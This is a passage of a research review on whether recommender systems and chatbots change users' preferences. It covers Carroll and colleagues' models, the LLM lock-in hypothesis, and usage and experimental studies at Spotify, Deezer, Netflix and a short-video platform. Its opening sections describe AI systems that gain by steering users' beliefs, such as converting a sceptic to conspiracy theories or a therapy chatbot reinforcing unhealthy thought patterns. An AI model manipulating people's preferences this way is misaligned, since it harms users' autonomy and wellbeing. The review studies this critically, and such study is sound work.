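| 10 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |

The system gains nothing by converting Bob at a planning length of 2, but it does at 3 or more. Scoring each moment by what the person thinks at that moment here favours an outcome that Bob would have rejected at the outset, though the method may sound respectful. A recommender does roughly the same thing when it uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time.

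The same numbers could describe a change for the better. Suppose Ruth rates her first Bartók quartet at −100 and every later one at +100, and would lose the taste if she stopped listening. Many people would want the system to play her the quartets. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. A formula that uses only the scores cannot distinguish the two cases.

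They also prove a more general result about systems that can permanently change a person's reward function. If the new function allows a higher long-run average reward than the system could achieve without the change, making the change will always be the better choice for a system that plans far enough ahead.

Shorter planning is only a partial remedy. It rules out strategies that take many steps and makes slow ones less worthwhile, but it also leaves long-term harms out of the system's calculations. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately but later makes users trust the recommendations less. A system with a planning length of 1 will always choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

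### Reward lock-in

The obvious alternative is to judge everything by a person's initial preferences. If Bob started as a sceptic, the system would then have no incentive to convert him. If he started as a believer, its best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later stopped believing, the system would restore his belief, against his wishes at the time.

Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". The system actively works to keep the person as they were, rather than just failing to update an old profile. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking people again from time to time what they want may not help, since someone whose preferences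 the system has preserved will repeat them.

Serving initial preferences can also change a person in ways they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every later step at −10.

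### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system gains by converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | It gains by converting him even at a planning length of 1 |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Reward lock-in, or Derek's unhappy life as a poet |
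| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on that course, and may still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how they would have changed | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with a planning length of 1 | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
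| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing is often the only option |

The researchers' rule, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if every possible version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system at all. From the permitted policies, it selects one for which no other would make one version better off without making another worse off. The sceptical Bob objects to the conspiracies, so the system must leave him alone. The same rule would prevent the system from playing Ruth the Bartók, because the Ruth who dislikes Bartók would object.

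The difficulty arises whenever a person's earlier and later preferences conflict. An objective based on one set of preferences can reward the system for overriding the other. If the system may only take actions that fit the person's preferences at every point in time, or if it must not affect how people change, it may have almost no actions left. A system that optimizes only one step ahead ignores the conflict but can still influence what the person comes to want.

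The researchers show that each of the eight objectives fails in at least one small, invented case, but this does not prove that no objective could work. They remain cautiously hopeful because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, without a theory of how to do it. They acknowledge as a limitation that their framework cannot directly represent what people want to become.

It is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for a feed, since a blank page, a chronological list and a random selection would each affect Ruth differently. Three of the eight objectives refer explicitly to a world without the system's influence, so designers would have to decide what doing nothing means before they could apply those three.

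### Lock-in across a society

A whole society's values could also become hard to change. One argument is that feeds could entrench anti-rational ideologies, which survive by discouraging criticism. A feed gives people more of what they already respond to, so those who like such an ideology see fewer objections to it. If extreme or persuasive versions also hold attention better, they spread further. People then become less able to recognise or answer opposing views, and the ideology might last long enough to block moral or intellectual progress.

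The second step is less well supported than the first, because research on whether recommenders promote extreme content has given mixed results. Platforms may have fixed some problems before researchers measured them, and a feed may reveal polarisation that it did not cause. Even if many people held closed views, society as a whole would not necessarily be locked into one of them. Personalised feeds could just as easily sustain hundreds of rival groups, each still opposed by the others.

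Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might close this gap, since many people use the same model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that such a model learns people's beliefs from its training data and repeats them back to users, who take the answers as independent confirmation. The next version of the model then learns from their increased confidence.

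In their mathematical model, a language model and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps collecting noisy but unbiased measurements. The language model combines everybody's beliefs, giving their stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the result a weight of λ₂. Nobody corrects for their own earlier belief being part of the answer they receive.

Each time old confidence passes from the people to the language model and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N is the number of people and λ₁ and λ₂ are the two weights. Old confidence fades and beliefs approach the truth if this factor is below 1. Above 1, old confidence grows with every round trip while new measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 people, the factor is about 0.25 when both weights are 0.05, about 1 when both are 0.1, and about 4 when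 both are 0.2.

That seems alarmingly low, but it assumes that the language model treats 100 people as 100 separate sources. If it gave them the combined weight of one person, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the model's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows. The mathematics also concerns a question with a right answer, so it applies to values only by analogy.

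They then ran a simulation in which a small language model played both 100 people and an "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. The people consulted the authority repeatedly. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the group ended up close to one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the convergence of their opinions is not surprising.

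To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and early versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and measured their diversity by how far apart two random concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

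By the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. People might use a new version of the chatbot for different tasks, and those who type about fewer moral topics have not necessarily changed their moral views. The study also did not test whether any loss of diversity was hard to reverse, as lock-in requires. The researchers suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters chatbot answers for randomly chosen users.

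### Looking for the strategy in real recommenders

No public study seems to have shown that a deployed recommender has learnt to change users' preferences to raise later engagement. In a talk at Cambridge, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) treated it as an open question whether real systems would act on the incentive to do so. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) deliberately trained simulated recommenders to shift political opinions, but said the work was not meant to prove that real recommenders were doing this or even that current systems could.

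Recommendation algorithms may not often learn to change users' tastes. Showing people what they already like brings an immediate and fairly reliable reward, while the benefit of changing their tastes is delayed and hard to distinguish from chance. But a platform with a billion users can detect average effects that wouldn't be noticeable in any one person.

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) reported that YouTube had adopted reinforcement learning after users grew bored with recommendations that kept them in narrow niches. Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, told a conference that the new system had raised views by nearly 1 per cent and, in a much-quoted remark, that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning, but said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias towards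 popular videos. Chen contrasted the "different state" with recommending familiar content, so the remark may describe moving people to new topics. In that case, the incentive to keep people watching would have widened the range of what they watched, at least for a while.

More recent evidence shows that a recommender's learning can easily be mistaken for a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and total use by 2.18 per cent, and engagement stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

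Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little evidence to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos. On this account, users' tastes stayed the same and the recommender's estimate of them improved. The recommender had not learned to boost the videos as a strategy, since the platform's staff made that decision. But users' clicks would have looked much the same if some of them had acquired a taste for celebrity content during the campaign.

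To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to measure preferences outside the feed, for example by offering randomly chosen groups the same mixed list before and after they use it. This would not be enough to show that the system had learnt to cause a change. To test for that, following Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a platform could train one copy of its recommender on simulated users whose tastes respond to recommendations and another on simulated users whose tastes do not, and compare what the two copies recommend. Outsiders could carry out the first test with volunteers, but only the platform has the software and data for the second.

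## What usage records show

Researchers can also study records of what real users did, without having to assume how easily recommendations influence them. But users choose how much to rely on recommendations, so heavy and light users may have differed before either group saw any.

### Recommended and self-chosen music

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) is based on records of more than 100 million people, who played songs about 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. It focuses on paying subscribers because Spotify limits what free users can choose.

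The researchers measured how alike two songs are using more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users. Software represented each song as an arrow in a 40-dimensional space, with arrows pointing in similar directions for songs that people often put in the same playlists. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs they play and the centre of all their listening. Similarity is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles, so a higher score means the listener's songs are less diverse. Among very active listeners, scores centre on about 0.5.

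Suppose Ruth plays two songs equally often. If both are by the Beatles and their arrows are 10 degrees apart, her score is 0.996. If one is funk and the other Gregorian chant, and their arrows are at right angles, her score is 0.71. The Gini coefficient would be 0 in both cases, because it doesn't measure how similar the songs are.

Anderson and colleagues then separated "organic" from "programmed" listening. Organic plays came from searches, users' own collections and playlists made by other users. Programmed plays came from personalised playlists, automatically generated radio stations and playlists curated by Spotify's staff, so this category is not purely algorithmic.

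For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was less diverse than organic listening, but this doesn't show that recommendations narrowed their listening as a whole. Suppose Ruth divides her own choices equally between cello music and folk, whose arrows are at right angles. Her organic score is 0.71. If a jazz station supplies a third of her plays, all with the same arrow at right angles to the other two, her programmed score is 1, the narrowest possible. But her overall score falls to 0.58, which means she listens more widely than before.

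The researchers also compared the same people's listening diversity over a year. It was fairly stable, with scores correlating at 0.72 one month apart and 0.56 a year apart. But they ranked each person against others who played about as much music, so this comparison would miss a narrowing that affected everyone equally.

Users whose listening became more diverse listened more to their own playlists and less to programmed sources than users whose listening became less diverse. Anderson and colleagues conclude that users who broadened their listening did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations. Their published comparison shows where the two groups' plays came from in July 2019, so it is stronger evidence that the groups differed than that individual users moved away from recommendations.

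Recommendations may have kept some people from finding new interests, or people who had found new interests may have needed fewer suggestions. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether recommendations caused the difference. Finding out would take an experiment like the one Spotify has run with podcasts. Organic listening can also include music that people first heard through a recommendation. If Ruth saves a folk song from a personalised playlist to her own playlist, every later play from there counts as organic.

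These findings describe Spotify in 2018 and 2019, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison at that scale on newer records, though more recent data exist. In *Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning*, Marey, Laclau and colleagues (2025) released 17 months of genre-labelled listening histories from 2,000 users of the French streaming service Deezer. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) combines Deezer records from 2022 with a survey of the same listeners' tastes and habits. Data like these could reveal gradual changes in listening, but testing the effect of recommendations would also require a record of how people reached each song.

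### Algorithms, editors and different kinds of listener

*Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) used usage records and distinguished algorithms from human editors. It studied 8,639 paying Deezer subscribers in France, who played about 51 million songs in 2019, and divided them into four groups by how they usually reached a song. The percentages for each route describe a typical member of each group.

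| Group | Users | Own choice | Algorithm | Editors | Dispersion | Plays going to the top 73 artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 989 | 36% | 58% | 6% | 0.39 | 17% |
| Editorial | 655 | 55% | 7% | 38% | 0.41 | 29% |
| Organic | 1,614 | 70% | 23% | 7% | 0.38 | 22% |
| Very organic | 5,381 | 94% | 2% | 4% | 0.28 | 29% |

Dispersion is the number of different songs divided by the number of plays, here calculated for each hour of the day and then averaged. A lower figure means more repetition. The top 73 artists are those who together accounted for a quarter of all plays.

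People who chose nearly everything themselves repeated songs the most. Algorithms supplied 9 per cent of the plays of the top 73 artists but between 15 and 18 per cent of the plays of less popular ones. Editors, by contrast, supplied a larger share of plays for popular artists, with 8 per cent for the 392 most popular and 5 per cent for everyone else.

The same route also had different results for different users. Those who relied on algorithms repeated songs most in their algorithmic listening and found more variety in editors' playlists. Those who mostly chose for themselves heard more varied music when they accepted suggestions from algorithms or editors. Some of this is arithmetic, because the more someone uses one route, the more chances they have to repeat a song there. Villermet and colleagues conclude that there is "no blanket answer" to whether recommendation goes with more or less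 diversity.

They also compared the subscribers with French radio stations. NRJ, a mainstream station, had a dispersion of only 0.03, and the top 73 artists made up 41 per cent of its plays. FIP, an eclectic public station, had a dispersion of 0.60, and those artists made up 2 per cent of its plays. Whether a recommender narrows someone's listening therefore depends partly on which station they would otherwise listen to.

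### Exploration and diversity

Recommended listening seems narrow on Spotify but varied on Deezer, partly because the two studies measured different things. If Ruth plays 200 cello pieces once each, her dispersion is 1, the maximum, even though the pieces are similar. If she plays ten songs from ten genres twenty times each, her dispersion is only 0.05, but by Anderson and colleagues' measure she listens widely.

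Mok, Way and colleagues (2022) found in *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* that exploring new songs and listening to diverse music were only weakly related. They followed 100,000 American subscribers from 2016 to 2019, through more than 8 billion plays. They counted the first time a user played a song as a discovery. They also measured weekly turnover, the share of a week's plays that went to songs the user had not played the week before. Diversity had a correlation of 0.15 with weekly turnover and 0.19 with discoveries over the four years. Listeners aged 18 to 24 discovered fewer songs than older listeners but played a more varied mix.

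Listeners also kept discovering music. After 10,000 plays they had heard about 2,700 different songs on average, and the number was still rising. Discoveries through programmed listening stayed at roughly the same share of all plays, while discoveries through users' own choices became less common over the first two years. This is evidence against the idea that recommenders limit people to what they already know, but it doesn't show that listeners' horizons grew, since a new song can closely resemble the old ones.

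Discoveries came in bursts that often lasted more than a week, so a researcher who looked at a short period could easily mistake a pause for a lasting loss of curiosity.

### Following or ignoring film recommendations

*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), an earlier study by the computer scientist Tien Nguyen and colleagues, compared people who followed recommendations with people who ignored them. It used records from MovieLens, a non-commercial site run by the University of Minnesota, where users rate films they have seen and get suggestions for others.

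According to Tien Nguyen's (2014) summary of the work, the researchers discarded each person's first fifteen ratings and the next three months of ratings. This gave the system time to learn the person's tastes and removed many ratings of films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. "Followers" took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, while "ignorers" never took any.

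The films MovieLens recommended became more alike over time, and so did the films people rated. But the choices of people who followed the recommendations narrowed less than those of people who ignored them. Tien Nguyen suggests that people naturally narrow their choices as their preferences develop, and that recommendations can slow this. The cautious simulated users in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* behave the same way.

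Ignorers may also have had unusually fixed tastes. If so, their choices would have narrowed more than other people's with or without recommendations, and the comparison would exaggerate any protective effect. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) describe the difference as slight and object that the comparison leaves out everyone who followed recommendations only some of the time.

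### Barrier-to-Exit

Ruth's listening might narrow because she is content with it, or because the recommender is slow to respond when she tries to change. Rakova and Chowdhury proposed a measure for the second case, called *Barrier-to-Exit*. It is meant to capture how much effort a user must make before a recommender detects that their preferences have changed.

For each category, the method adds up a user's ratings in each period, giving more weight to items that fit the category closely. It sets thresholds two standard deviations (a measure of spread) above and below the recent average. A user counts as having changed preferences when their total falls from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. The barrier is the sum of the totals in between.

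Suppose the thresholds for Ruth's ratings of books about music stay at 8 and 2. If her monthly totals are 9, 6, 5, 4 and 1, her barrier is 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. If they are 9, 5 and 1, it is 5. The higher figure might mean that the system kept recommending music books after she had lost interest, or that she lost interest gradually. The formula includes her ratings but not the recommendations she saw, so it cannot show which happened.

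Rakova and Chowdhury illustrated the measure with a single MovieLens user and warned that it would not easily generalise across users. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) nevertheless applied a version of the measure to more than 50,000 people who rated books on Amazon between 1998 and 2018. After adjusting for how many ratings people gave and for differences between users and book categories, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over twenty years.

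The full dataset covered about 15 million users, but Rystrøm kept only those with more than twenty ratings whose preferences had changed by this definition. Rystrøm acknowledges that this sampling bias rules out conclusions about Amazon's customers in general. The sample also excludes users whose preferences never changed, including any who were completely locked in, who would be the most important to study.

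Ratings are also probably only a small part of what Amazon's system learns from, with purchases and browsing likely to matter more. The long-term trend is less certain because there were few observations from the early years. Rystrøm concludes that the study provides no "smoking gun" for preference manipulation. The rise is a reason to investigate further, ideally with records of what Amazon recommended.

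### Departures, ageing and changing catalogues

The average diversity of listening on a service can rise because narrow listeners leave at a higher rate than broad ones, even if nobody's listening changes. Among Spotify's least active subscribers, Anderson and colleagues found that the narrowest listeners were about 25 percentage points more likely than the broadest to have left a year later. If a service has 100 narrow listeners and 100 broad ones, and loses half of the narrow listeners but only a quarter of the broad ones, broad listeners go from 50 to 60 per cent of its users.

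Researchers can avoid this false rise by following the same people throughout, but then they learn nothing about those who left. Mok and colleagues included only people who subscribed for all four years. They checked that this group resembled other subscribers in age, activity and number of genres played, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Changes that come with age can also be mistaken for effects of recommendation. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) examines how musical preferences vary with age, using fifteen years of records from more than 40,000 users of the music site Last.fm. The University of Primorska reports that younger people tended to explore a wide range of contemporary music. Alan Said, one of the researchers, told the University of Gothenburg that older listeners want recommendations that reflect their personal tastes and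 nostalgia. If Ruth's listening narrowed between the ages of 40 and 55, we could not tell from her records alone how much of the change was due to software. Age groups can also move in opposite directions on the same service. In Mok and colleagues' data, the youngest users' listening became more diverse over the four years, while that of users over 45 ended up the least diverse.

The catalogue changes too. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks arrived each day in April, though they accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that by June their share of new uploads had exceeded half at its peak.

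If users play 50 of the 100 tracks in a catalogue and the service then adds 100 tracks that nobody plays, the share of the catalogue played falls from a half to a quarter. Collective diversity seems to have fallen, although everyone listens as before. Deezer plans to remove AI-generated tracks that nobody has streamed for six months, which would make diversity seem to rise. Researchers can partly solve this problem by counting only tracks that were available throughout the study period. But Deezer also excludes AI-generated music from algorithmic recommendations, so users who search for themselves choose from a different catalogue than the one used for recommendations.

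### Stronger comparisons

Even with these problems, usage records can refute sweeping claims. For example, Mok and colleagues studied subscribers who used a recommender for years and still discovered new songs. Records can also show how common a pattern is and how long it lasts.

Researchers can study causes by comparing people whose circumstances changed with similar people whose circumstances did not. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) used Spotify records to test whether moving to another American state changes musical taste. The researchers identified people's home states from where they spent the holidays, then paired people who had moved away with people of the same gender, age group and home state who still lived there. Tastes were generally hard to change, but they reflected both where people lived now and where they had lived before. This is better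 evidence than simply comparing states, though people who move may already differ from those who stay in ways that the matching missed.

A similar study of recommendation could use an app update that put personalised playlists on the home screen of some phones months before others. Researchers would pair users with similar listening histories and follow both groups after the update. Users would not have chosen when to receive it, so a difference that appeared only afterwards would be much better evidence that the software had changed what they listened to.

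## Experiments on what people watch, hear and use

A platform can randomly assign its users to different recommenders instead of looking for similar people who happened to get different recommendations. If the groups are large, they start out with only small, chance differences, so a later difference between them is very probably an effect of the recommendations. But the experiment measures only the difference between two particular designs. The control group often has a recommender too, and the result then depends heavily on which one it has.

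### Personalised and popular podcasts

In April 2019, Spotify was trying to interest its music listeners in podcasts. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed a two-week trial on 852,937 paying subscribers in seventeen countries who had never played or followed a podcast in the app. Four of the six authors worked at Spotify. All of the subscribers saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's Home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the ten using each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country.

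The personalised shelf raised podcast streams per user by 28.90 per cent. The whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. The number of users who played at least one rose by 36.33 per cent, while the researchers estimate that those who would have played one anyway played slightly fewer podcasts.

To measure individual diversity, the researchers used thirteen categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated each listener's Shannon entropy:

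H = −Σ s ln s

Here s is the share of a person's streams in one category, and Σ sums over the categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0. An even split scores 0.69 across two categories and 1.10 across three. Among people who played any podcasts, the average score was 11.51 per cent lower with the personalised shelf. The gap was about 0.07, roughly the difference between an even split across two categories and a 68 to 32 split.

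Collective diversity rose by 5.96 per cent on the main measure, which was how far each listener's mix of categories differed from the average mix. Plays also spread more evenly across the thousand most-played podcasts (the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642).

An invented example shows how both changes can happen together. Suppose Ruth and two neighbours all play the same three shows from the popular list, one about comedy, one about news and one about crime. With personalised lists, Ruth instead plays three shows about music, one neighbour plays three about sport and the other plays three about business. Each person's entropy falls from 1.10 to 0, while the number of different shows played across the group rises from three to nine, which is the reverse of the diversity paradox.

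The fall in individual diversity is less certain than the rise in streams. It describes only people who listened, and the personalised shelf changed who listened. Averaged over everyone in the trial, entropy was 21.16 per cent higher with the personalised shelf, because people who played nothing count as 0. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found a fall of 11.29 per cent. That estimate assumes that age, gender and account age are enough to predict who would have listened with either shelf.

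Another problem is that the score depends on how many category labels a show has. "World's Best Parents" had four labels, so someone who played nothing else would score 1.39, while someone who played only a show with one label would score 0. The people drawn in by the personalised shelf played only about 1.5 podcasts each. With so few plays per person, a good part of the difference could come from how creators labelled their shows, but the researchers could not tell how much.

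The shelf also increased plays that began outside the Home screen, such as from a search or the user's library, by 10.47 per cent, and lowered their individual diversity by 3.31 per cent. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore be able to affect preferences. But the shelf disappeared as soon as someone played or followed any podcast. A user who liked a recommended show might well find the next episode through their library, and the log would count that as a play from outside the Home screen even if the user's tastes had not changed.

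After the trial, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some vanished, so these listeners showed no sign of lock-in. But two weeks is a short time for lock-in to develop, and people who had never played a podcast on Spotify had few listening habits there to change. Spotify also removed the shelf for a while and later restored it in a less prominent place, which left fewer chances for a lasting difference to appear.

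The ten recommendations stayed the same whatever the user did, so the trial tested an initial push towards podcasts without the feedback loop in which users' choices shape later recommendations.

### An improving recommender at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* compares two personalised recommenders in a Netflix trial that covered 8,559,252 subscribers and ran for 60 days between February and April 2025. Netflix kept some subscribers on the recommender as it stood at the start of the trial. Others got the version that most customers had, which engineers kept improving. For example, they redesigned ranking models and changed how much actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings counted in training. None of the changes was meant to favour titles at a particular level of popularity.

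The researchers ranked titles by number of plays and called the top 5 per cent "superstars", the next 45 per cent the "middle tail" and the bottom half the "long tail". With the improving recommender, recommendations and viewing moved from the superstars to the middle tail, while the long tail's share hardly changed.

The study measured concentration by squaring each title's share of the total and adding up the squares. Four titles with equal shares give 0.25. If one has 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the result is 0.52. By this measure, recommendations became 5.7 per cent less concentrated and plays 1.2 per cent less. The smaller figure for plays is unsurprising, because people can still search for a hit that the homepage no longer promotes.

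The researchers think recommenders default to hits when they have too little data to predict what someone would like. Suppose the title Ruth would most enjoy is a moderately well-known documentary about a youth orchestra. The older software can't identify it from her records, so it offers the season's big thriller. Better software can infer more from the same records and offer her the documentary. People who prefer the thriller were already getting it, so they gain little. Obscure titles also gain little, because hardly anyone has watched them and even good software has almost no data on them. A recommender can therefore become much better at finding what people like while still almost never showing them half the catalogue.

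The trial had small effects on engagement. Viewing hours rose by 0.37 per cent, plays by 0.62 per cent and the number of different titles per person by 1.2 per cent. But these changes came from about two months of routine engineering. The paper cites an estimate that returning to the main method of ten years ago would cut the number of days on which people watch something by 4 per cent. The trial raised that number by 0.21 per cent, about a twentieth as much.

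The paper's closest measure of individual diversity is the number of different titles, which doesn't show how much those titles differed from one another. A shift from superstars to the middle tail is a change in the popularity of what people watch, and could make one person's viewing broader or narrower.

The evidence on how well titles matched subscribers' tastes is mixed. Subscribers found about 1.3 per cent more titles that they watched for at least half an hour on the first day (or to the end, if shorter), and gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs-up ratings. But the *share* of titles that passed the half-hour mark fell slightly, as did the share with a thumbs-up, possibly because people who watch more reach titles they care less about. The researchers tried to allow for this but could not establish whether the newly recommended titles suited people better or worse than the ones they replaced.

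All six authors worked at Netflix during the project, and the finding that its recommender spreads attention beyond the most popular titles suits the company. But they also reported the less flattering figures on match quality.

### How one video can retrain a feed

A campaign of bedtime reminders on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to *forced exploration*, in which an outside decision makes the system show something it would not otherwise have shown, and the system then learns from the response.

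Suppose a system shows Ruth a clip only if it predicts at least a 9 per cent chance that she will watch it. Early on, she watched 1 of 20 celebrity clips, so the system predicts 5 per cent and stops showing them. She would actually watch 30 per cent of them, but clips she never sees produce no evidence, so the mistake persists. Luo and colleagues call this an "inaction zone", because ordinary use produces too little information to justify changing the recommendations.

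Then the campaign puts one celebrity clip into her feed, and she watches it. She has now watched 2 of the 21 celebrity clips she has been shown, or 9.5 per cent, which is enough for such clips to qualify without the boost. If she watches three of the next ten, her total rises to 5 out of 31, or 16 per cent, and the system shows her still more. Her feed remains different even though the platform has stopped boosting the clips.

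If she had skipped the boosted clip, her record would have been 1 out of 21 and nothing would have changed. A small boost like this can raise average use even if most people ignore it, because the system changes what it recommends mainly for those who respond.

The real campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, with reminder videos by twenty-eight celebrities that usually lasted less than thirty seconds. The platform boosted the videos for a tenth of its users, and Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of them with 100,000 who got no boost. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, and users typically get about 400 videos a day. In the boosted group, 18.48 per cent received a reminder, against 2.26 per cent of the control group. If the whole effect came through people who saw a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use nearly doubled that week.

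Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use in the boosted group was still 3.6 per cent higher. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect.

### Discovering a taste or creating one

Luo and colleagues argue that the software learnt more about tastes people already had. After the campaign, the boosted group's feeds contained relatively more videos about games, anime and celebrities, and fewer about books, cars and farming. Topics that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds generally gained the most. This is what one would expect if the system had updated its estimates of these users' tastes.

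People watched a larger share of what the system recommended, and the increase was spread across nearly all topics. It was not clearly related to how close a topic was to celebrity videos, as it should have been if the reminders had worked as advertisements for those videos. A general fondness for the app is also an unlikely explanation, because viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign's change to the ranking did not affect, stayed the same.

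The researchers expected the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, on the theory that the system's predictions about them were the least certain. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

It is also odd that games gained more than celebrity videos. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.89 per cent higher than in the control group (about 4.1 per cent of the feed instead of 3.9), while the share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.58 per cent higher. One would expect the reverse if the system had mainly detected a taste for celebrities. Perhaps it inferred something broader about what these people enjoy late at night. Or perhaps feeds contain more games at night anyway, and extra night-time use raised games' average share.

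Discovery is still the better explanation of how the effect began, because one short clip is unlikely to give thousands of people a new taste. What happened later is harder to judge. Once the system had classified Ruth as liking games, it would have shown her more of them for weeks, and she might have become fonder of them than she was in April. The system could detect a mild taste and then strengthen it, and the platform's records would look much the same in both phases.

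A further experiment could separate the software's learning from a change in the users. The platform could show the reminders to everyone in the boosted group but discard the responses of a randomly chosen half before training its models. If late-night use stayed high even among people whose responses were discarded, the reminders must have changed the people, for example by getting them into the habit of staying up. If it stayed high only among the others, the cause would be the software's learning. Neither result would show whether people were glad of the change, a question Luo and colleagues leave open.

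### Twenty kinds of electronic music

The trials on Spotify and Netflix tested software designed to raise consumption. In contrast, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, studied how deliberately varied recommendations affect people. They recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal, mostly under 33, who listened to music every day but not often to electronic music.

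The study lasted twelve weeks. Porcaro and colleagues recorded participants' usual listening for the first four weeks and used the last four to see whether any effects endured. In the middle four weeks, participants listened every weekday to a three-minute mix of excerpts from four tracks. For half of them, each of the twenty sessions came from a different genre of electronic music. The other half heard only trance, a fast and danceable genre. The researchers explain in the published paper that they kept each session uniform in both groups because a jarring mix might have driven people away.

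Variety had its clearest effect on curiosity. After each session, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with 9 in the trance group, and the varied group's playlists had about three times as many views. Some people in the varied group explored music even after sessions that most of the group had disliked, while people in the trance group sometimes liked a session but didn't explore further. A platform that counted only likes could have concluded that trance was the better choice, although the difference in likes was too uncertain to support that conclusion.

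Variety also changed some beliefs about the genre. At the start, 79 per cent of the varied group rejected the idea that electronic music uses many acoustic instruments, but about half did after the sessions and a month later. The trance group's view hardly changed, which makes sense because trance seldom uses such instruments. In the final survey, the varied group also reported a larger shift towards seeing electronic music as a genre with many styles that suits different situations, though participants had to recall their initial beliefs. The groups did not differ on most of the other stereotypes, such as those about the artists.

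The results on openness are much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants said whether they would be open to an hour of electronic music once a month, every two weeks, once a week, twice a week or every day, which gave a score from 0 to 5. The score rose slightly during the four weeks of music, but a month later the increase was no longer statistically significant. The increase also didn't differ between the groups, so there is no good evidence that variety caused it. The median score was already 4 at the start, which left little room for it to rise. Because everyone heard some electronic music, the study cannot separate the effect of the music from that of answering the same questions six times.

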